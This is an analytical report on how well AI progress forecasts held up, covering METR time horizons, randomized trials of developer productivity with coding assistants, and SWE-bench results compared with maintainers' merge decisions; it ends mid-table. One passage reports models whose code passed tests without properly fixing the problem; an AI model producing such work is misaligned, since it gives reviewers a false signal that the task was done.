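The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss, though its size depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project measures from 72%, a score OpenAI had announced for its o3 model, so the actual gain was 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. Aaron Staley, replying to tdo in August 2025, measured from roughly 64%, the best score when the scenario came out, so the gain was 10.5 of 21 points, or half.

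The 85% target may also have been close to unreachable. If about 16% of the tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's later audit implied, a model that solved only the sound ones would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, so the scenario predicted an 85% score at least four months too early. But this is weak evidence that agents' underlying ability was growing at a fifth or half of the predicted speed.

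The time horizon forecast has two grades because the original graph contained an error. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread noticed that the graph's accelerating line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Against that line, which is the one readers saw, progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Against a central trajectory from the project's actual April 2025 model, which is a fairer test of the method, it ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

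The overall grade of 65% also depends on weighting. The authors first averaged within categories such as revenue, benchmarks and computing power, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%), because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors preferred the lower category figures because they thought computing power was less informative about the pace of AI progress, which is a defensible choice.

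The AI Futures Project converted its grade of 0.65 into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario had coding fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves that date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project shifted this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Within two months, it was moving its forecasts for the automated coder earlier again.

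Two of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 have since moved in opposite directions. The project's original model implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. For the strongest model on METR's older tasks, Malo and colleagues list a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a ratio of 5.6. If that ratio held on the new tasks, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, roughly a twenty-fifth of the prediction. The same trajectory was almost exactly on pace at the start of the year, but a curve that bends upward can match the data for its first nine months and be far off in the next twelve. Comparing the prediction with internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam puts the overestimate at more than a hundredfold.

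The scenario's prediction about AI speeding up its own research has held up better. The prediction was that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This looked too high in February, partly because the forecasters had overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025, as one of them explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is close to the prediction, though it covers one company and a broader measure of progress. If both November figures are roughly right, a lab got about the predicted acceleration from agents with far shorter horizons than the scenario assumed. That would undermine forecasts in which AI accelerates research only after it reaches a particular horizon.

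### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. On benchmarks, Epoch AI found their median forecasts fairly accurate:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
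|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench marks the level of a strong human solution, and scores can exceed it. The survey's starting figures went out of date within weeks because OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. With o3's score as the starting point, the actual gain on SWE-bench was 56% of the forecast gain.

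Some forecasters who expected high SWE-bench scores argued that companies were training hard for the benchmark and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Both arguments were sound, but neither could be used to predict where the curve would level off. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit suggests a rate of at least 16%, so faulty tasks now look like a better explanation. On Cybench, many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm regulators, and this guess about publicity strategy made their forecasts worse.

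People who expected human-level machines later than 2030 did slightly better on the survey's questions than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are therefore little help in deciding whose long-range view to trust. Two people can agree on next year's SWE-bench score and still disagree by decades about when programmers will stop being necessary, because they disagree about what the score means.

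Forecasters made their largest errors on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline, which was $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the right baseline, the growth they expected would have given about $22 billion, still well short. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also forecast too little revenue, at $17 billion, but overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. Demand for the assistants grew faster than even people with very high expectations of AI had predicted.

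### A market on the doubling time

For 2026, AI Digest asked forecasters to predict METR's doubling time itself. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a matching market, where people bet with play money and the prices work as probabilities. By March, the market gave these odds:

| Doubling time | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 18% |
| 3 to 3.5 months | 18% |
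| 3.5 to 4 months | 17% |
| 4 to 4.5 months | 17% |
| 4.5 to 5 months | 8% |
| 5 months or more | 21% |

These prices put the median at about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 that METR reported in November. But traders had already seen METR's new suite and the result for Opus 4.6. In January, before either came out, one trader bet heavily against a doubling time under three months, an outcome then priced at 7%. By March its price had risen to 18%, so two months of new data account for much of the market's apparent foresight.

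The market can't settle yet, and the result will depend on the rule for fitting the line. The record rose from about five hours in November 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.4 doublings in a year, or one every five months. METR's fitted trend gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to one trader, the market's rule is to fit a line to the record-setting models from the 12 months before each new record, so including or excluding one model at the edge of that window could move the result from one row of the table to another.

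The market's rules also allow a new METR suite, but only if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same task lengths. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision on whether the November tasks qualify. Lifland helped write *AI 2027* and has published forecasts that depend on the same trend. He may well judge fairly, but an outside referee would make the result more convincing to people who disagree with those forecasts.

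### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. In the same remarks, he said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

Amodei's prediction failed if he meant all code everywhere. Google, an early adopter of these tools, put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, seven months after the first deadline and a month after the second. If he meant only Anthropic's own code, the prediction may have come true roughly on time. In October 2025 he said it was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, though nobody outside those companies could check the count.

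Even within one company, whether the prediction came true can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the invoice firm merges 10,000 lines of code in a month and AI wrote 9,000 of them, or 90%. But 6,000 of the AI's lines belong to a script that converted old records, ran once and was deleted. Without that script, AI wrote 3,000 of 4,000 lines, or 75%. The firm also merged 100 pull requests that month, and agents opened 40 of them, so by that measure the share is 40%. All three figures are accurate, but only the 90% figure would make the prediction correct.

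None of the three figures measures supervision. Amodei's remark about design implied that programmers would still have to direct the work, no matter how much of the code AI wrote.

Other predictions from Anthropic have similar problems. A Redwood Research analyst examined the company's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. The analyst gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted more precise predictions and some that could be checked earlier. The analyst had to supply a definition before estimating that the prediction had around a 6% chance of coming true.

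### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes the company's definition of the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". OpenAI's full definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

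Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that nobody outside OpenAI helped choose the goal, define it, measure progress or judge the result. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but complains that they mostly concern spending and volume. For example, OpenAI counted 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human labour. Kahn calls this research output, but effort is an input, and an agent that spent three days on a dead end would raise the number. OpenAI cautioned that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these metrics.

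The goal is easy to meet because its definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. An agent that finished one in five multi-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, could arguably qualify. OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now delegate a lot of work, but it gives little information about how much direction that work needs.

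A stricter test of OpenAI's goal could have used 40 research tasks of two to three days each, chosen by an outside evaluator. The agent would get a written request and at most one correction per task. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had done the work, and OpenAI would meet the goal if they found at least half of the results usable. A company could run such a test without revealing the research.

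OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but no one else can judge whether it has succeeded without a figure for how much less human input the system should need.

### Which methods erred, and in which direction

| Method | Quantity | Error |
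|---|---|---|
| Straight line through 2023–24 models | 50% horizon of later models | Too low, by a median factor of 3.6 |
| Long-run trend, raised slightly (Cotra, January) | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Close so far |
| Judgement after one strong model (Cotra, March) | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Probably too high, about fourfold |
| Accelerating curve (*AI 2027*) | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Far too high, perhaps 25-fold |
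| Scenario and survey | SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too high, by 7 to 11 points |
| Survey | Cybersecurity and computer-use scores, 2025 | Too low, by 13 to 20 points |
| Survey | AI company revenue, 2025 | Too low, by a factor of 1.9 |

Horizon forecasts that extended the old trend were too low when progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, while those that assumed ever-faster growth were too high in 2026. Forecasters therefore can't fix their estimates by always adjusting in one direction. The most accurate forecast used a long-run trend with a modest allowance for recent acceleration, but it is only one forecast, and a slightly different set of METR tasks could have made it look worse.

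Forecasts of the horizon were commonly off by a factor of about four over one to two years, which suggests how wide a range to give. Allowing for that much error in either direction turns the earlier projection of about 270 hours for November 2027 into a range of roughly 70 to 1,100 hours, from less than two working weeks to more than six working months.

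## What controlled trials show about working with assistants

Several of the forecasts above rest partly on people's impressions of how much coding assistants help them. The AI Futures Project, for example, used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. Randomized trials can check such impressions. Researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, so a large difference in average time probably comes from the AI. In METR's first such trial, the programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

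### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to those projects for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed real bugs, feature requests and other work, and split anything that would take more than about two hours into smaller tasks. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work to the project's usual review and reported how long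 it had taken, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for.

The average AI-allowed task took 34% longer than the average task without AI. But by bad luck, the coin flips had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI equals 1 if the programmer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and the proportional change in time is eᵇ − 1. With the correction, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

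| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The programmers, before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A programmer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have guessed that the task would have taken 89 minutes without AI.

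The programmers were still reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time. The outside experts had no such experience to mislead them but did worse, even though Becker and colleagues had described the projects to them and offered to pay them for accuracy.

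### Why AI slowed these programmers down

Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the other ten.

Overconfidence in AI was one of the five factors. Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped. They kept using it, presumably because they thought it was helping.

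The programmers also knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on tasks they had done many times before than on unfamiliar ones. One programmer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Another said no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

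The remaining three explanations concern the assistants, which did worse in large, complex projects. They also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. Finally, they were unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and starting again. Even after accepting AI-written code, 56% of programmers often had to make major changes to it.

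The data did not support some of the obvious objections to the slowdown finding. Most programmers used a similar editor with and without AI, and were still slower with AI. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The programmers mostly used the best models then available, and cheating was rare. It is less clear whether they did more work per task with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. All these comparisons split a small trial into smaller subsets, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one of them.

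Earlier experiments had found large speed-ups, including one in which programmers with GitHub Copilot built a basic web server 56% faster. That result is compatible with METR's because the program was small and new. The assistant didn't have to understand a decade of project history, and the programmers had more use for help than they would with code they had known for years.

Sixteen developers are too few to settle the average effect, even in METR's setting. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and found the data compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. There is stronger evidence for the gap between felt and measured speed. Even at the favourable end of METR's interval, tasks took 2% longer, while the developers thought they had taken 20% less time.

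### What the gap does to forecasts

The programmers in METR's trial estimated a 20% cut in time, which is a speed-up of 1.25, but they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed. Anthropic's staff also reported an uplift of 1.25 at first, and later reported 4. If they overestimated by the same ratio in the later report, the true figure was about 2.7. Using 2.7 instead of 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's August calculation would move his date for the automated coder from September 2027 to about January 2028, assuming his other inputs stayed the same.

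The effect on the growth rate is harder to predict. The AI Futures Project assumed that a constant overestimate would leave it unchanged, but its forecasters extrapolated uplift minus 1, and a small error in uplift changes that number a lot when uplift is close to 1. If the staff had always reported 1.2 times their true uplift, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold rather than 12-fold. If the first true figure was below 1, as uplift was in METR's trial, no growth rate can be calculated. A constant overestimate therefore makes the starting point too high and the growth too slow, and these two errors shift the forecast date in opposite directions.

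### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of whom worked on smaller or younger projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
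|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

An 18% cut in time makes a programmer about 1.22 times as fast. A 4% cut gives 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound on uplift.

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up. The change since the first trial is more informative. If the estimates for the original and returning programmers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. But six of the original programmers didn't return, and those who did may have been unusual.

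The main problem was that fewer programmers would accept random assignment, which could mean working without AI. Some declined to take part. Of the programmers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

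To see how this biases the result, suppose a programmer at the invoice firm has ten tasks. Six are small fixes that take 60 minutes without AI and 54 with it. The other four suit a coding agent well and take five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 26 hours | 9.4 hours | 64% |
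| Six small fixes and one large task | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 42% |
| Six small fixes only | 6 hours | 5.4 hours | 10% |

In every row, the coin flip still gives a fair estimate for the tasks the programmer submitted, but none for the tasks held back.

Unfinished tasks can add a similar bias. Some programmers were less likely to complete a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it is.

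Measuring how long a task took also became harder. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes writing a request and checking the result, and does something else during the 40 minutes in which the agent runs. The task took either 10 minutes or 50, depending on whether the agent's running time counts. METR considered this problem less serious than the missing programmers and tasks.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up, which seems right. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The trial's numbers alone are too weak to support that. The refusals are also evidence, since people rarely turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool they consider useless. But they show only what programmers expected from AI, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be.

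### Estimating time saved from transcripts

If programmers won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the work would have taken them. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. Amy Deng, who ran the analysis, calculated for each person and day

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

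The time with AI was the total of the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. A language model estimated the time without AI by reading a condensed version of each transcript and judging how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work, excluding anything that failed or was abandoned. For the seven people, the estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time with AI.

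Deng treats these as soft upper bounds on how much more productive her colleagues had become. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, though usually longer, and she could compare them on only 34 transcripts. When she asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, every answer was below her estimate. Her figures may well be too high, since people who overestimate their own speed-up, as METR's first group did, would be expected to give answers above hers.

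A larger difficulty is that people do different work when they have an agent. Deng looked at eight pull requests by one colleague and found that work which wouldn't have been done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose a person spends one hour on work that the model estimates at four hours. The time savings factor is 4 if the extra work was worth as much as the rest, but only about 2.1 if the extra work was worth nothing. The true factor is probably somewhere in between, and it can't be determined from a transcript.

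Epoch AI applied a similar method to engineers' output and also concluded that it gives an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. For this reason, METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. At the invoice firm, an agent might halve the time for bug fixes and also take an hour to build a sales dashboard that would have taken a week but that nobody uses. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4-fold and twofold, though METR gave reasons to doubt that the change was that large.

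Deng's method also misses some supervision time. If someone types messages for an hour and then reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, it mostly leaves out the half hour. Including it would cut a factor of 4 to about 2.7. The error is largest for people who review most carefully.

In the transcripts, the person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Any benefit from running agents in parallel would not have shown up in METR's first trial, where people did one task at a time. Deng cautions that the parallel work may have been less valuable, and seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the higher savings.

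### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR's latest design avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. The research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster.

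Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI best. Measuring active human time also avoids having to decide how to count the time an agent spends working alone.

The 1.8 figure measures one model against another, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown or the 18% saving, which are measured against working without AI. To link them, we would need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps on the same task. If people worked 1.2 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as they did unaided, they would work about 2.2 times as fast with Fable 5.

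A speed-up measured in this way also depends on how quickly progress on the task slows. Suppose that people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 32 after five hours of work, and to 30 after eight. A newer model that got it down to 30 minutes in five hours would count as 1.6 times as fast, although its users' script would be only two minutes faster at the five-hour mark. On a task where every extra hour brought a large gain, the same two-minute lead would give a much smaller speed-up.

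Repeating the test on many tasks would reduce this problem and may not cost much. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes choosing about 50 tasks every few months and having engineers attempt them with different models, for roughly $10,000 per new model. Forecasters would then have a measured trend in how much human time a job needs, instead of surveys. METR's pilot is one point in such a series, on a checkable task whose result is the script's running time.

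### The human time that the trials counted

Only the 2025 recordings show in detail how supervision fits into a working day. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. In a 71-minute task, that is about six minutes of review and cleanup and three of waiting, plus the time spent writing prompts. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI-written code.

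Those shares describe assistants that mostly worked while the programmer watched, so they are a poor guide to the work of someone who starts three agents and comes back later. The pilot's drop from 8 hours to 4.4 is more recent, but it is a total, so it doesn't show which part of supervision shrank. The newer model might have needed fewer corrections, or it might have produced better ideas for speeding up the script while people still had to check each idea just as much.

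The 2025 trial also counted only the time of the developer doing the task, which included making changes a reviewer asked for but not the reviewer's own time. If an assistant saves the developer 30 minutes but adds 40 minutes to a colleague's review, the trial would record a speed-up even though the team lost ten minutes. The results also exclude any faults that surface months after the merge.

A trial made up entirely of experienced programmers cannot show how much of the supervision requires their experience. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the same agent's work to experts and less experienced people, then compare how long each group took and how many faults it let through.

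## Whether benchmark success carries over to real work

An agent solves a SWE-bench task if its code passes the hidden tests. On a real project, someone responsible for the code must also be willing to merge it. For example, an agent could fix an invoice export that omits the last day by copying the entire export function and changing one line of the copy. The tests would pass, but a colleague who had to maintain both copies would probably send the change back.

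### What maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written the code.

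METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were fairly noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose work the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would therefore score 50%.

Even with this allowance, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points lower than test scores, and without it the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 33% with the allowance.

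Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The merge rate barely rose with Claude Opus 4, though many fixes that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than Anthropic's models.

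Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and a maintainer can often get a code-quality problem fixed by asking. The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study measured unassisted success, so a fix that needs one round of comments still counts as a failure.

The size of the gap depends on the 68% baseline. The projects had already merged the human fixes, so some maintainers may have recognized them and accepted them more readily. If the true baseline were 50%, the models' adjusted merge rate would be about 45% and the gap would be only 12 points.

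Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. But METR hadn't chosen those fixes at random, and OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 often failed found many faulty tests.

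Most of the tasks were small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR comparison. That comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and used METR's own staff as reviewers. A 500-line change gives a maintainer much more to object to, so the gap could well be wider for large features.

METR also calculated 50% time horizons from the same tasks, first with the tests as the judge and then with the maintainers:

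| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference is about 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months of progress at the pace METR measured in November. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but the horizon based on the tests was longer for every model.

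It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The gap shrank on scikit-learn, one of the three projects. The study also doesn't cover any models from 2026, so METR's summary that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of test-passing fixes may no longer be right.

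Joel Becker and Nate Rush, two of the researchers listed in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, had also worked on METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The slowdown was surprising because the best models at that time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the finding that half of the passing code would be rejected makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

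### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers how agents do on tasks given to them by people in its research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, a person had stepped in during more than half.

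The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, used an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it estimated these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents probably finish many more of these tasks when a person intervenes. If interventions were as common in October as in the September report, unassisted successes made up less than half of all successes on the longer tasks, so the total success rate, including assisted successes, was above 70%. The two reports used different methods, and some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. But a researcher who corrects the agent once or twice may get a usable result about twice as often as one who lets it work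 unassisted.

Results also varied a lot by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its output to users. Task length could explain some of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

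The trend is harder to interpret because success rates differ between types of work and researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks, and never improve. If debugging makes up 26% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn from experience and raise that share to 72% by October, the rate is 46%. OpenAI's figure could in principle have doubled this way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point in more general terms.

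Such a large change in seven months seems unlikely, and there can also be bias in the opposite direction. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were delegating more complex tasks than before. If the tasks within each time band had become harder, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

The September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier can't judge 30 tasks out of 100, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70, the true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The excluded tasks probably include many judgement tasks, whose results are hard to confirm, so the published rates may describe the more clear-cut part of the researchers' work.

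Researchers may find agents useful even when the agents' unassisted success rate is low. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and METR's trials have shown that people's impressions of their tools can be very unreliable. Researchers interviewed for the report also criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

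### From success rates to horizons

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into very rough time horizons. Treat every task in a band as if its length were the geometric mean of the band's limits, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer one. For each band,

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length and p is the success rate. The right-hand side for October is −0.16 for the shorter band and −0.62 for the longer one. The bands are one doubling apart, so b is 0.46, and h is 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46), or about 2.2 hours. The same steps for March give 51 minutes.

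| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. But each curve is based on only two percentages, so these estimates are uncertain. If the March figure for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, exactly METR's pace. At 11%, it would have doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons are even less certain because they are much shorter than the tasks in either band. Changing October's 35% by two points in either direction would put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes.

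October's 50% horizon is more reliable because 46% is close to 50%. That horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reported for public models in November.

### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google's October figure was that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so at most about 12% went through without that help. This 12% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all code changes, including those where a programmer never tried to hand over the whole job, and because one useful comment halfway through could count as steering.

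Google also published data on task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Ramez Naam used this data and OpenAI's November data to compare the tasks agents complete inside the two companies with the tasks they should complete according to popular forecasts. He estimated 80% horizons for both companies, and his published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above.

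To get the forecasts, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons. When he matched the scores to the models the companies were using, the projected 80% horizons were 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either projection.

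Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. In an addendum to his article, he discusses three criticisms of the comparison, which concern the index he used, the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, and tasks that were impossible to complete. A bigger issue may be whose time the hours refer to.

### Does the gap come from the index?

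The index explains only part of the gap. Naam also projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, wherever it was made. That is far too long to be a good estimate of METR's measure, since METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50% success, or perhaps 5 hours at 80%.

Using METR's results directly avoids the conversion. The table assumes that Naam used the same internal estimates of 12 and 9 minutes throughout:

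| Source of the benchmark horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
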